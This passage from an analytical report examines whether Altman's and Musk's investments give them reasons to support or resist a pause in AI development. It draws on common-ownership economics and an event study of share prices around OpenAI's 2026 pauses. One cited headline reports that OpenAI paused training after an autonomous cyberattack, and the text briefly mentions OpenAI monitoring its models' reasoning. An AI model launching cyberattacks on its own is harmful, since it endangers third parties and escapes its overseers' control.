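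On the day of Altman's testimony, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public. They said Altman's conduct raised serious legal questions. The SEC declined to comment. By the end of June, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*). A confidential filing lets the SEC read about related-party deals before the public does. Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026, which also delays public disclosure.

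Altman's main defence is *recusal*, which means stepping out of a decision because of a personal interest in it. He said he had recused himself on both sides of the 2024 Helion agreement and had not signed it. When Molo asked what that involved, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He had still suggested the partnership to OpenAI's board and recommended it. About Reddit, he said other people were in the room with him and the board would approve any final terms.

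When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, some directors felt they knew too little about his startups to tell how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. The new board that formed after his return set up the audit committee and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, but never published the details. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, told the Journal that he saw every day why Altman was uniquely qualified to lead the company, but that statement does not explain how the board examined the Helion proposal.

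OpenAI turned down an investment that its chief executive had asked for and that could have added billions to his fortune. This is some evidence that the safeguards work, although the proposal got far before anyone rejected it.

Altman also points out that he has no direct equity in OpenAI. In court he acknowledged a small indirect interest through an old investment by Y Combinator. He had told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and Molo suggested that this had misled senators. Altman's lawyers accused Molo of making unsubstantiated allegations, according to Tech Brew. Altman later called the interest a "tiny, tiny sliver" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). The interest is relevant to whether he was candid, but if it is as small as he says, it can hardly affect what he would gain or lose from a pause.

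### Which holdings would suffer from a pause at OpenAI

Helion and Cerebras are suppliers, or hope to be. Helion has no electricity to sell yet, so it would lose no sales if OpenAI paused for a few months. It has promised Microsoft the output of its first plant, from 2028. But Helion's next investors might offer less if they came to think that AI would need less power in the 2030s. A long joint pause might persuade them of that, but a pause by OpenAI alone probably would not, because other developers would keep building data centres.

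Cerebras could lose orders sooner, but OpenAI would still need its chips if it stopped training new models and kept ChatGPT running. The chips are for *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. OpenAI would need fewer of them if the pause delayed new products or drove users away.

Retro Biosciences has a partnership with OpenAI, and might have to wait longer for better models to use in its research if OpenAI paused. It could keep using the existing models or switch to another developer's. The same is probably true of Formation Bio. A pause would affect either company's value much less than whether its drugs work.

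Stripe could lose or gain. It might process fewer payments if ChatGPT sold fewer subscriptions, but it could make up the difference if customers moved to other AI companies that use Stripe. In 2026 it also agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*. Customers might well go there to replace OpenAI's models. Most of Stripe's business is unrelated to OpenAI, so Altman's $633 million would probably change little either way.

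A stake in a rival developer would be the most obvious way to profit from a pause at OpenAI. The court's list, the House letter and the Journal's April article don't name one. This is limited evidence that Altman has no such stake, because the list covered only companies that had done business with OpenAI, so a rival would have had no reason to be on it. He has also invested in hundreds of companies, and most of their names are not publicly known.

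However, Altman has no known stake that would make him richer if Anthropic stopped. Musk, by contrast, owns a competitor to Anthropic and also collects rent from Anthropic. When Altman questioned Anthropic's safety the day before its listing, he may have been helping OpenAI compete for investors, but he had no known shares of his own in a rival to promote.

### Brockman's shares

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, did take shares. He confirmed in court that they were worth close to $30 billion, according to Drew's *Greg Brockman’s Rough Day*. That is about 3.5 percent of the company at the $850 billion valuation OpenAI then expected for its listing. Forbes later put his fortune at $25.5 billion, about eight times Altman's, according to The Business Index's *Greg Brockman Is Now Worth Eight Times More Than Sam Altman* (2026).

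An eighth of Brockman's fortune is $3.2 billion, less than Altman's Helion stake alone would be worth at the June price. Forbes may have valued those shares more cautiously or subtracted debts. Altman has borrowed from JPMorgan against his startup shares and used the money to invest in other companies. A fall in valuations can badly hurt such a borrower, because the lender may ask for repayment or for more shares as security.

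The trial revealed that Brockman held stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to the House letter. *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* names both men as backers of Helion. As OpenAI's president, Brockman would be a natural person to question a deal that favoured Altman's investments, but he also profits when some of them do well.

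His OpenAI shares almost certainly matter more to him than these other stakes. The following comparison uses $30 billion for those shares, $4.1 billion for Altman's stake in Helion and $20 million for his stake in Cerebras. The percentage falls are assumptions, larger for OpenAI when it pauses alone and larger for the suppliers when everyone pauses:

| Who pauses | Assumed fall in value | Altman's loss | Brockman's loss on OpenAI |
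|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | OpenAI 10%, Helion 2%, Cerebras 20% | $0.09bn | $3.0bn |
| All leading developers | OpenAI 4%, Helion 20%, Cerebras 50% | $0.83bn | $1.2bn |

If OpenAI paused alone, Brockman would lose far more than Altman. In a joint pause, Brockman's loss would be less than half as large, while Altman's would be about nine times as large. Altman would also lose a larger share of his known holdings in a joint pause, about 17 percent compared with about 4 percent for Brockman.

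Different assumptions would change the numbers, but Altman would still prefer OpenAI to pause alone as long as a joint pause did more damage to Helion. He has instead backed a slowdown by all the developers together, the kind of pause his investments give him most reason to fear, and this counts slightly in his favour. Because an investor loses no money by supporting a slowdown in general terms, it would count for more if he had backed a binding agreement that was about to take effect.

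### Does owning no shares make Altman freer to pause?

Altman says safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He has also said that OpenAI is ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could, and that if the share price falls after a listing, "then it falls". This is easier for Altman to say because he owns almost none of the shares, but OpenAI did halt some of its training in 2026.

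Those halts are poor evidence that Altman's lack of equity was decisive, because they went ahead while Brockman, who had one of the largest fortunes in the industry at stake, was president. Altman also needs the support of people who own shares. He testified that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, as Lopatto (2026) reported, and the investors whose money OpenAI needs own shares too. The board can dismiss him, and by April some shareholders were privately asking whether he should lead the company through a listing.

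Altman may have non-financial reasons to keep going. When an interviewer asked in September whether he did the job for power, he said that would be closer to the truth, and that he wanted interesting, impactful work and to leave a mark. In a long pause, OpenAI could lose its place among the leading developers and his job could matter less, which could influence him whether or not he owns shares.

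I think it overstates the case to say that Altman's outside investments pay off only while demand for AI keeps growing, and that he would therefore lose too much by stopping. About four fifths of the value of his known stakes in OpenAI's business partners is now in Helion, and that stake depends much more on whether Helion can generate electricity at a competitive price than on whether OpenAI trains a model this year or next. If Helion can, it will be able to sell to anyone who needs electricity, but growing demand for AI won't save the company if it can't.

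Altman's investments could also affect a pause earlier and less visibly, through the contracts OpenAI signs. A developer with large fixed bills for chips and power finds it harder to stop, because the bills continue while growth slows. Wallstreetcn, citing The Information, reported in June that OpenAI had committed to $665 billion of purchases. The Cerebras order is a little over $20 billion, about 3 percent of that total, and Altman owns very little of Cerebras. The Helion contract gives OpenAI a right to buy, with no reported obligation. His holdings may have influenced particular deals, but they explain little of the purchase commitments that could make OpenAI reluctant to pause.

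Altman now regrets turning down shares. He told Vanity Fair that it had been a "big trust-destroying thing", and in November he said he should have followed Brockman's advice to accept equity, according to NDTV Profit. Public companies usually give their chief executives shares and restrict their outside investments, to keep them focused on the company's success. If OpenAI did the same, outsiders would have less reason to suspect that Altman's startups were influencing its contracts. But a 1 percent stake would be worth $8.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation, so a pause that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost him $850 million, almost ten times his loss in the table's first row.

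## Studies of common owners in other industries

Musk's and Altman's holdings show how a pause would affect their wealth, but people don't always do what pays best. AI developers have paused too few times for anyone to measure how their owners behave. The closest statistical evidence comes from industries where many investors have owned parts of two or more competing firms. Economists call such an investor a *common owner*.

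### Drug projects that a competitor buys and drops

A company that already sells a drug has less to gain from a new one for the same disease than an outsider. Suppose a start-up is working on a drug that would cost $30 million to finish and would earn $60 million, $40 million of it taken from the earnings of an older drug. The start-up would finish it, for a profit of $30 million. If the company that sells the older drug owned the project, it would not finish it, because it would spend $30 million to raise its total earnings by only $20 million. But it would pay up to $40 million for the start-up, since it would lose that much if the new drug went on sale. The start-up's owners would accept anything above $30 million, so they could agree on a price, and the buyer would then drop the project.

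Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this behaviour among 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. About 22 percent of the projects belonged to a company that was later bought. Nearly a quarter of these acquired projects overlapped with the buyer's own work, meaning that the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition by the same biological mechanism.

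One of their examples is Questcor, which had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used for infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a possible competitor, and did not develop it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that Questcor had bought Synacthen to protect its monopoly.

Buyers drop many of the projects they acquire, often for good reasons, so a count of dropped projects would prove little. Cunningham and colleagues instead compared overlapping projects with other acquired projects, and checked each year for signs of life such as a new trial or patent application:

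| Outcome after the purchase | Overlapping projects compared with other acquired projects |
|---|---|
| Development activity in a given year | 23.4% less likely |
| The same, in markets with few competing drugs | 36.3% less likely |
| The same, in markets with more competing drugs | No clear difference |
| No further activity at all | 20.9% more likely |

The main estimate is a 23.4 percent reduction, but its standard error is large enough that the true reduction could be anywhere from about 2 to 45 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from projects that stopped at once and never restarted. There was no sign that buyers kept overlapping projects going at a slower pace.

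Cunningham and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the gap. It was even wider when the seller had a single project, which counts against the idea that buyers acquire many projects and keep only the best. Buyers do not seem to have been after the seller's scientists, since only 22 percent of the inventors ended up working for the buyer. The overlapping projects were not already fading before the sale. Purchases of competing projects also clustered just below the price at which the buyer would have had to notify the US competition authorities, which is hard to explain if the overlap was a coincidence.

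The evidence has two main weaknesses. Companies rarely announce that they have ended a project, so the researchers mostly had to infer it from a lack of activity. Companies also choose what they buy, so overlapping projects may differ from other projects in ways that don't appear in any database.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped with the buyer's own, so most buyers with a competing drug probably had other motives. The overall effect on society is also unclear, because the hope of selling to a big company encourages people to start drug projects.

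The consultancy Lear later searched for killer acquisitions on behalf of the European Commission. It reviewed 6,315 pharmaceutical deals from 2014 to 2018 and found 240 that involved closely competing research projects, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Commission study on Killer Acquisitions in Pharma*. In 183 of these, at least one of the competing projects ended. This is weak evidence that the acquisitions ended the projects, because most drug projects fail anyway and the count has no comparison group. Lear identified 89 deals that may have deserved a closer look from competition authorities, according to MLex's *Killer acquisition concerns highlighted by EU study of pharma sector* (2024). The law firm Freshfields judged in *The Dark Side of the Moon* that the study had found no conclusive evidence.

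### Venture investors who back two competitors

A company that buys a start-up outright controls its projects. Venture capital firms usually own only part of the start-ups they back, which makes them a closer match for Musk and Altman. Li, Liu and Taylor (2019), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, studied what these firms do when they have backed two companies developing similar drugs and one pulls ahead.

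Li and colleagues studied 1,045 drug projects in the first phase of human trials, at 481 US start-ups with 764 venture investors, according to Knowledge at Wharton. About 39 percent of the start-ups shared an investor with a close competitor. After a competitor's drug advanced, start-ups that shared an investor with that competitor were less likely than those that did not to move their own drug forward, and less likely to receive new venture funding. Other investors often failed to make up the missing money.

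In 2012 the venture firm NEA had stakes in two Boston start-ups, Intarcia and Rhythm, both testing obesity drugs. Rhythm's drug reached the second phase of trials that December. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which switched from obesity to diabetes.

Such a decision can save money that two companies would have spent on the same research, or it can protect the leader from competition. Li and colleagues found signs of both. The effects were stronger where research cost more, as one would expect if investors wanted to avoid paying twice, and where the drugs were more alike and had fewer competitors, as one would expect if they wanted market power. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues emphasised that investors stifled competition, though only in limited circumstances. In the final version, they concluded that shared investors both benefit and harm society.

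An investor who knows both companies well may also be a better judge of which drug will work, and would then have good reason to drop the laggard even without a stake in the leader. Some investors also meddle in research whether or not they own a competitor. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does VC Activism Backfire in Startup Experimentation?*, found that biotech start-ups backed by smaller, more focused venture firms progress more slowly in clinical trials. These start-ups tend to drop projects because others take priority, and less often because of poor quality or a lack of money. If the investors who own competing start-ups are also the ones who meddle most, part of the apparent effect of common ownership may be due to meddling instead.

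Technology start-ups may be a better guide to AI than drug companies, and shared investors do not always hurt them. Leccese found that a technology start-up raises more money when its investor has already backed another company in the same business. The company the investor backed first does worse, unless both investments came in the same year. These findings concern funding, and an investor can favour one company without halting work at the other.

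Grennan and Lowry (2024) are more optimistic in *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*. They expect shared investors to help start-ups collaborate and advance technology faster. That might be good for most industries, but it is less reassuring when the aim is to slow AI development.

### Airline fares and managers' pay

The best-known research on common owners concerns large investment funds that hold shares in most US airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2014) tests whether fares rise on routes where the competing airlines share more owners.

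They used an index based on the profit weight, which measures how much one company's decision-maker values a competitor's profit. The ordinary index of market concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, so a route that two airlines split equally scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. To account for common ownership, their index also multiplies the two airlines' shares by each other and by the profit weight, and adds the result once for each airline. With a profit weight of 0.2, this adds 2 × 0.2 × 50 × 50 = 1,000, so the route scores 6,000.

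In the US airline industry, common ownership raised this index by ten times the increase that antitrust authorities presume likely to enhance market power. Fares on a route also tended to rise when common ownership on that route rose. Azar and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at ownership changes that followed the combination of two large investors. This is better evidence than the general correlation, since investors of that size are unlikely to combine because of fares on particular routes. *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years* (Tecu, 2021) described the work as potentially the first empirical evidence that common ownership reduces competition.

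Other economists objected that the index mixes ownership with market shares. If an airline becomes more popular on a route, its market share and fares can both change while its owners stay the same. The critics ran placebo tests and concluded that common ownership did not raise fares. The original authors rejected the tests, and the dispute continued in print.

A second objection is that an investment fund does not set fares. For its holdings to matter, the fund must want less competition, have some influence over the airline, and give managers a reason to go along. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2022), in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, proposed that managers' pay gives them that reason. If their wealth depends little on how well their own company does, they have less to gain from competing for customers, and no fund needs to tell them to compete less.

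Antón and colleagues found that managers' wealth was less sensitive to company performance where common ownership was higher. They also studied a mutual fund trading scandal, which changed who owned some companies for reasons largely unrelated to how those companies paid their managers, and they argue that the results support a causal link. The evidence from the scandal applies mainly to companies whose shares the affected funds had held, and those companies may not be typical. A weaker link between pay and performance also does not prove that managers competed less.

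Altman's wealth is even less tied to his company's performance, though this is his own choice and not a result of shared investors. If Antón and colleagues are right, a chief executive in his position has less reason than most to compete hard for customers, and so perhaps less reason to resist a pause.

Diversified funds may even have the opposite effect from other common owners. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* reports that ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, is associated with lower fares, while ownership by other investors with stakes in several airlines is associated with higher ones. A fund that owns part of nearly every large company also owns the businesses that buy plane tickets, so it gains less from high fares. An investor whose money is mostly in airlines lacks that reason to avoid high fares. Musk's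 fortune is concentrated in two companies, so he is more like that investor than like Vanguard.

### When common ownership speeds up research

Common owners can also lead companies to do more research. In *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (2019), López and Vives model competitors that sell the same product and spend money on research to lower the cost of making it. Some of what each company learns leaks to the others, which economists call a *spillover*.

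A company with no stake in its competitors ignores two effects of its research on them. Its discoveries help them cut costs, and its own lower costs let it take their customers. If its owners also own part of the competitors, it takes both effects into account. When competitors benefit a lot from its discoveries (large spillovers), that benefit outweighs the loss of customers, and common ownership raises both research and output. When spillovers are small, the lost customers matter more, and common ownership reduces both. At intermediate levels of spillover, companies do more research but sell less.

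This is a theoretical result, but US patent data show a similar pattern. Common ownership is associated with more patents among companies that use similar technology and fewer among companies that sell similar products. The type of owner seems to matter too. *Common Ownership Types and Their Effects on Innovation and Competition* (Borochin, Yang and Zhang, 2018) used mergers between financial institutions to study changes in ownership, and found that companies produced more patents when they shared focused, long-term investors.

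If the same logic applied to AI, the effect would depend on the kind of research. A published method for detecting deception in a model has large spillovers because it can help every developer, so common ownership should encourage such work. A secret training technique helps only the company that has it, at least for a while, so common ownership should discourage it. This pattern would be close to ideal for safety, but techniques for making models more capable often leak too. AI developers also sell similar products and use similar technology, so the two effects work in opposite directions.

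*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that less competition would mean more safety. It models an AI provider and several companies that build competing products on its technology. These companies compete partly on safety, which pushes them to spend more on it. When competition is strong, removing the rivalry over safety lowers that spending. But competition also cuts profits, which leaves less money for safety. In the racing models, by contrast, developers compete by cutting safety. Which account is closer to the truth depends on how well customers can recognise a safe product and how willing they are to pay for it.

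### Money moved between companies under one owner

Musk has larger stakes in some of his companies than in others, which may give him a reason to move value between them. Economists call such transfers *tunnelling*. Much of the evidence comes from India, where one family often controls a group of companies and owns far more of some than of others.

The transfers are hard to observe directly, so Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, in *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, looked at profits. When an industry has a good year, its overall results show roughly how much extra profit each company in it should make. If a company in which the family has a small stake makes less than that, and the family's other company makes more than its own industry would explain, the family may have moved the difference. Bertrand and colleagues found a significant amount of this, much of it through *non-operating profit*, meaning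 gains and losses outside a company's main business, such as interest on loans.

Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, disputed how economists had read evidence of tunneling. Companies with different business strategies may respond differently to the same good year, even if no one is moving money. Using Indian data, they reported that accounting for strategy as well as governance reversed an influential earlier finding. They argue that researchers should always study the two together. The incentive to tunnel is therefore clearer than the evidence that owners in these groups act on it.

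In the best-documented sale between Musk's companies, Tesla sold batteries to xAI at a healthy profit, which offers little support for the idea that he drains Tesla. The Indian method doesn't help much here because it relies on finding a pattern across many companies. With only two, a weak year at Tesla could just as easily be due to a new Chinese competitor or an unpopular car.

### Investors in several AI developers

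Venture capital firms used to back only one company in each new field because they considered investing in direct competitors a conflict of interest. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) named Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital among the firms abandoning this rule. By September 2026, at least 95 investors had invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PitchBook data in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). That is about 41 percent of OpenAI's roughly 230 investors and 32 percent of Anthropic's roughly 300. NDTV reported that many of the shared investors had also backed xAI.

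These figures count investors but do not show whether any of them changed what a developer did. Many investors probably own too little to have much influence. Venture firms that backed Facebook and Uber early ended up with about 11 percent and a board seat, but Anthropic and OpenAI have raised so much money from so many investors that most venture firms cannot expect the same. Sound Ventures, one of the first to back both developers, asked Altman and Amodei for permission before doing so, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

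The big technology companies own much more. The commentator Siegler estimated in 2026 that Amazon had about 20 percent of Anthropic and 6 percent of OpenAI, while Microsoft had 1.3 percent of Anthropic and 23 percent of OpenAI. On those figures, Amazon would gain from a pause at OpenAI if Anthropic picked up more than 30 percent of what OpenAI lost. Microsoft would gain from a pause at Anthropic if OpenAI picked up 6 percent of what Anthropic lost. These calculations leave out Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud contracts with the two developers, on which a pause at either one could lose them money.

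Neither company can order a pause, because neither controls the board of OpenAI or Anthropic. When Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, it had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings, according to Data Center Dynamics. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which classifies the links between AI companies, separates investments from ownership that brings control.

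Researchers disagree about whether these ties weaken competition. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that they most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, in which the technology companies supply money and computing and the developers specialise in building models. FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Jing, who worked on that investigation, points out that some of the investments in effect required the developer to spend money on the investor's cloud service.

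Jing also raises two concerns about SpaceX's computing deal with Anthropic. SpaceX could use its position as a supplier to pressure Anthropic, or it could compete less hard because it earns so much from Anthropic's success. Jing, who owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, offers these as possibilities and does not show that either has happened.

### From drugs and airlines to AI

The main doubt about the airline research is whether common owners can influence the airlines at all. This doubt hardly applies to Musk, who runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes. Li and colleagues also found that drug start-ups responded more strongly when the shared investor had a larger stake. So the effect of cross-holdings could well be larger for Musk than for the average investor in these studies. Altman also runs his company, but he has no known stake in a competing developer, so these studies are much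 less relevant to him.

The number of competitors, however, suggests a weaker effect in AI. In the drug study, half the projects were in markets with no more than about two competing drugs on sale, and the effect was concentrated there. SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models, and several Chinese developers are not far behind. By that standard AI is a crowded market, and if one developer stops, its owner's other company may get only a small part of the business. But Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for crowded markets is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the average one.

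In the venture capital study, the shared investor held back the company that had fallen behind. This weakens the hope that cross-holdings will lead to useful pauses, because the most capable models usually pose the greatest danger. Musk does not own part of Anthropic, but the rent gives him some of the same incentives as a shared investor. If he halted Grok and leased its chips to Anthropic, he too would hold back the company that is behind and speed up the leader.

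Drug companies in these studies also stopped projects for good, which saves the whole cost of finishing them. A developer that pauses for two months still pays its staff and most of its computing bills, so it saves much less. But a short delay can do more harm in AI, where a competitor may release a better model within weeks, than in medicine, where a patent protects a successful drug for years. The drug results are therefore weak evidence of how often an owner would want a temporary halt, even if they are right about permanent ones.

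Economists who study killer acquisitions treat a stopped project as a likely harm, because patients lose a treatment when a company shelves a good drug to protect its profits. But when an AI company halts a dangerous model, the public may still benefit, even if the company does so to help its owner's other business.

For safety, the more worrying error is failing to stop when a model is dangerous, and none of these studies measures that. They compare projects that ended with projects that continued, but don't identify which of the continued projects should have ended. A closer parallel would be a side effect discovered in a whole class of drugs. Researchers could then see whether companies whose owners also had stakes in competing drugs were slower or quicker to withdraw their own. The equivalent in AI would be a flaw found in several developers' models at about the same time.

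## How share prices moved when AI developers slowed or spoke of slowing

The calculations for Musk and Altman depended on assumptions about how much a pause would cost each company and how much of that loss a rival would gain. Share prices offer a rough check on those assumptions. Rivals' shares should rise on news of a pause if investors expect the rivals to benefit, but nearly all AI-related shares should fall if investors take the pause as a sign that the whole industry will grow more slowly. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, and shortly before the second pause the heads of several developers called for the whole industry to slow down.

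### What an event study measures

An *event study* compares a share's move on the day of some news with the move it would probably have made anyway. Researchers first look at how the share behaved over the previous months. Suppose it usually moves β times as far as the market, and drifts by α on days when the market stands still. If the share returns *R* on the day of the news and the market returns *M*, the share's *abnormal return* is

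*R* − (α + β*M*)

On 14 September 2026, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia fell 3.4 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.5 percent. If we assume, for illustration, that Nvidia usually moves twice as far as the index and that α is close to zero, Nvidia should have fallen about 1 percent. The remaining 2.4 percentage points of the fall are the abnormal return.

That number means little unless it is large compared with the share's usual moves. *Tesla Inc. (TSLA)*, a page of price statistics, puts Tesla's volatility over the year to August at 46.7 percent, which implies a typical daily move of about 3 percent, so a rise or fall of less than about 6 percent could easily be chance. SpaceX's share price was even more erratic after its listing. It moved by over 4 percent on more than half of its first 14 trading days and twice rose by more than 19 percent, according to *Space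 Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*, Investing.com's page on the company.

The index is also an imperfect benchmark, because AI companies make up a large part of it. Choe (2026) reported in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that on 14 September Nvidia pulled the S&P 500 down more than any other company, while more of the index's shares rose than fell. Subtracting the index's movement therefore removes some of the effect that the study is meant to measure.

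Other news on the same day is usually the biggest problem. Unrelated news averages out over hundreds of similar events, but when there are only a handful, somebody has to check what else could have moved the price on each day.

The table gives moves at the close of trading unless it states another time. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Share or index | 26 June: OpenAI may delay its listing | 18 August: OpenAI announces a pause | 14 September: calls for a joint slowdown | 4 December: OpenAI's revenue stalls |
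|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | – | −0.7% | −0.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | – | −1.3% | −0.6% | −2.4% |
| Nvidia | – | −2.3% | −3.4% | −7.8% |
| Oracle | −3% | – | – | −9.5% |
| CoreWeave | −2% | – | – | −12.2% |
| SpaceX | +0.2% | – | −2% | −4.9% |
| Alphabet | – | – | almost +2% (morning) | −2.5% (overnight) |
| Microsoft | – | – | +1.6% (morning) | −1.7% (overnight) |
| SoftBank | – | – | −10.7% | as much as −10% (during the day) |
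| Anthropic | not listed | not listed | not listed | +4.1% |
| Business software | Workday, over +9% | – | Adobe, +3% (morning) | Salesforce, −1.5% |

### June: a report that OpenAI might delay its listing

On 25 June The New York Times reported that financial pressure might lead OpenAI to delay selling shares to the public. Shares in Oracle, which has a $300 billion cloud contract with OpenAI, fell about 3 percent the next day, according to 鲍 in *“OpenAI推迟上市”之下*, an article for Wallstreetcn. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, fell 2 and 6 percent respectively.

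Among business software companies, ServiceNow and Workday each rose more than 9 percent, and Figma, which makes design software, rose more than 10 percent. Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar, thought the listing news was the main reason Oracle fell, and called that news good for companies that make software applications and bad for those that supply cloud infrastructure. Adam Tindle of Raymond James warned that nobody can attribute a single day's moves precisely, but he noticed that the companies that gained most were those investors had most expected AI to displace.

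Any value that OpenAI's troubles shifted to other companies that day seems to have gone mostly outside the AI industry. SpaceX, which competes with OpenAI through Grok, rose only 0.15 percent. The formula for a pause includes only what a rival developer gains, so business that returns to Workday doesn't benefit someone who owns part of Grok. However, this news was about OpenAI's finances, and investors might react differently to a healthy company that stops for safety reasons.

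### OpenAI's two pauses

The August announcement is the best available test of how a unilateral pause affects share prices, and it had no visible effect. *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, carried the news at 2:11 p.m. New York time on 18 August (2:11 a.m. on the 19th in Beijing), less than two hours before trading ended. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) appeared after the close.

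Chip and data-storage shares fell sharply on 18 August. But *US stocks fall for 3rd straight day as bond yields, oil weigh* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) attributes the day's losses to bond yields, oil prices and the slump in those shares, without mentioning OpenAI. Business Standard's *Wall Street Retreats as AI Stocks Slip and Treasury Yields Remain Elevated* (2026) doesn't mention the pause either. It reports that Meta fell 4.4 percent as a trial over social media and children opened, an example of how a company's own news can outweigh other influences on its share price.

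On 19 August, the first full day of trading after the announcement, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite each rose 0.2 percent, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 8/19/2026* (2026). The US Treasury had also announced a move that could ease pressure in the bond market, which could also explain this small rise. Tesla gained less than 1 percent over the four trading days from 17 to 20 August.

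Investors had little reason to panic. The two-week halt was already over when OpenAI announced it, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). The company's biggest planned training run was still on hold, with no published restart date, but customers could keep using ChatGPT. To monitor its models' reasoning, OpenAI was also building a system that would need 20 percent more computing power. This kind of caution may benefit companies that sell chips.

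OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. Nvidia's shares rose 13 percent over a period that includes the whole pause, from about $211 on 14 September (Los Angeles Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*) to a record close of $239.24 on 6 October (finanzen.at, *Better AI Stock*, 2026). SpaceX's shares rose 5 percent between the end of August and the end of September, according to the month-end prices in Digrin's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)*.

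Too much else happened in those weeks to isolate the effect of the pause. The rises make it unlikely that a 12-day halt at OpenAI did serious lasting damage to its main chip supplier, but a gain or loss of 1 or 2 percent would be impossible to detect.

### September: talk of a joint slowdown

Investors reacted much more strongly when several developers merely talked about slowing down together. Amodei published his call for a slower pace on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk soon backed it. Markets were closed, so the first trades after the news came on Monday.

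Among chipmakers, Nvidia fell 3.4 percent in a day, AMD 4 percent and Intel 6 percent. Two funds that hold a range of chip companies lost 4.4 and 5.3 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*. Companies that had profited from supplying electricity to data centres also fell. By mid-morning the equipment maker GE Vernova was down 8 percent and the power company Constellation 5.4 percent, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026).

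There was other bad news too. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5 percent for the first time since 2023, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*. Oil rose after attacks on Saudi energy infrastructure. But higher oil prices and interest rates hurt most companies, and most shares in the S&P 500 rose that day. Software makers rose again, with Intuit up 5.6 percent in the morning and Autodesk 4.4 percent, though some of this may have been a rebound after several days of selling. The fall was largely confined to AI's suppliers, while companies threatened by AI rose, which fits the slowdown news much better than it fits the oil price.

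SoftBank's fall of 10.7 percent is harder to interpret. The Japanese company owns a large part of OpenAI, so its share price is one of the few public signs of what investors think OpenAI is worth. But over the same weekend, Altman also said that OpenAI would not list in 2026, which meant SoftBank would have to wait longer for a chance to turn its stake into cash. The closing price alone can't show how much each piece of news contributed to the fall.

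Surprisingly, some of the companies building AI rose. Alphabet, Google's parent, was up almost 2 percent in the morning, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta 1.4 percent, according to *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). The communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, closed 2.8 percent higher, according to *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (Xinhua, 2026), so those two companies' gains probably lasted.

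Roytburg reported explanations from two analysts. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson argued that if AI progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and collect the profits from the ones they already had. Dan Ives said that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up.

Ives was describing diversion of customers to a rival. Luria was describing a saving that a company would make even if it won no new customers, and that would directly reduce chipmakers' sales. Alphabet's rise fits both accounts. Amazon's 1.6 percent fall counts against Luria's, because Amazon also spends heavily on data centres. Ives's account works only if some developers don't join the slowdown, because Gemini would have no time to catch up if Google stopped along with the others.

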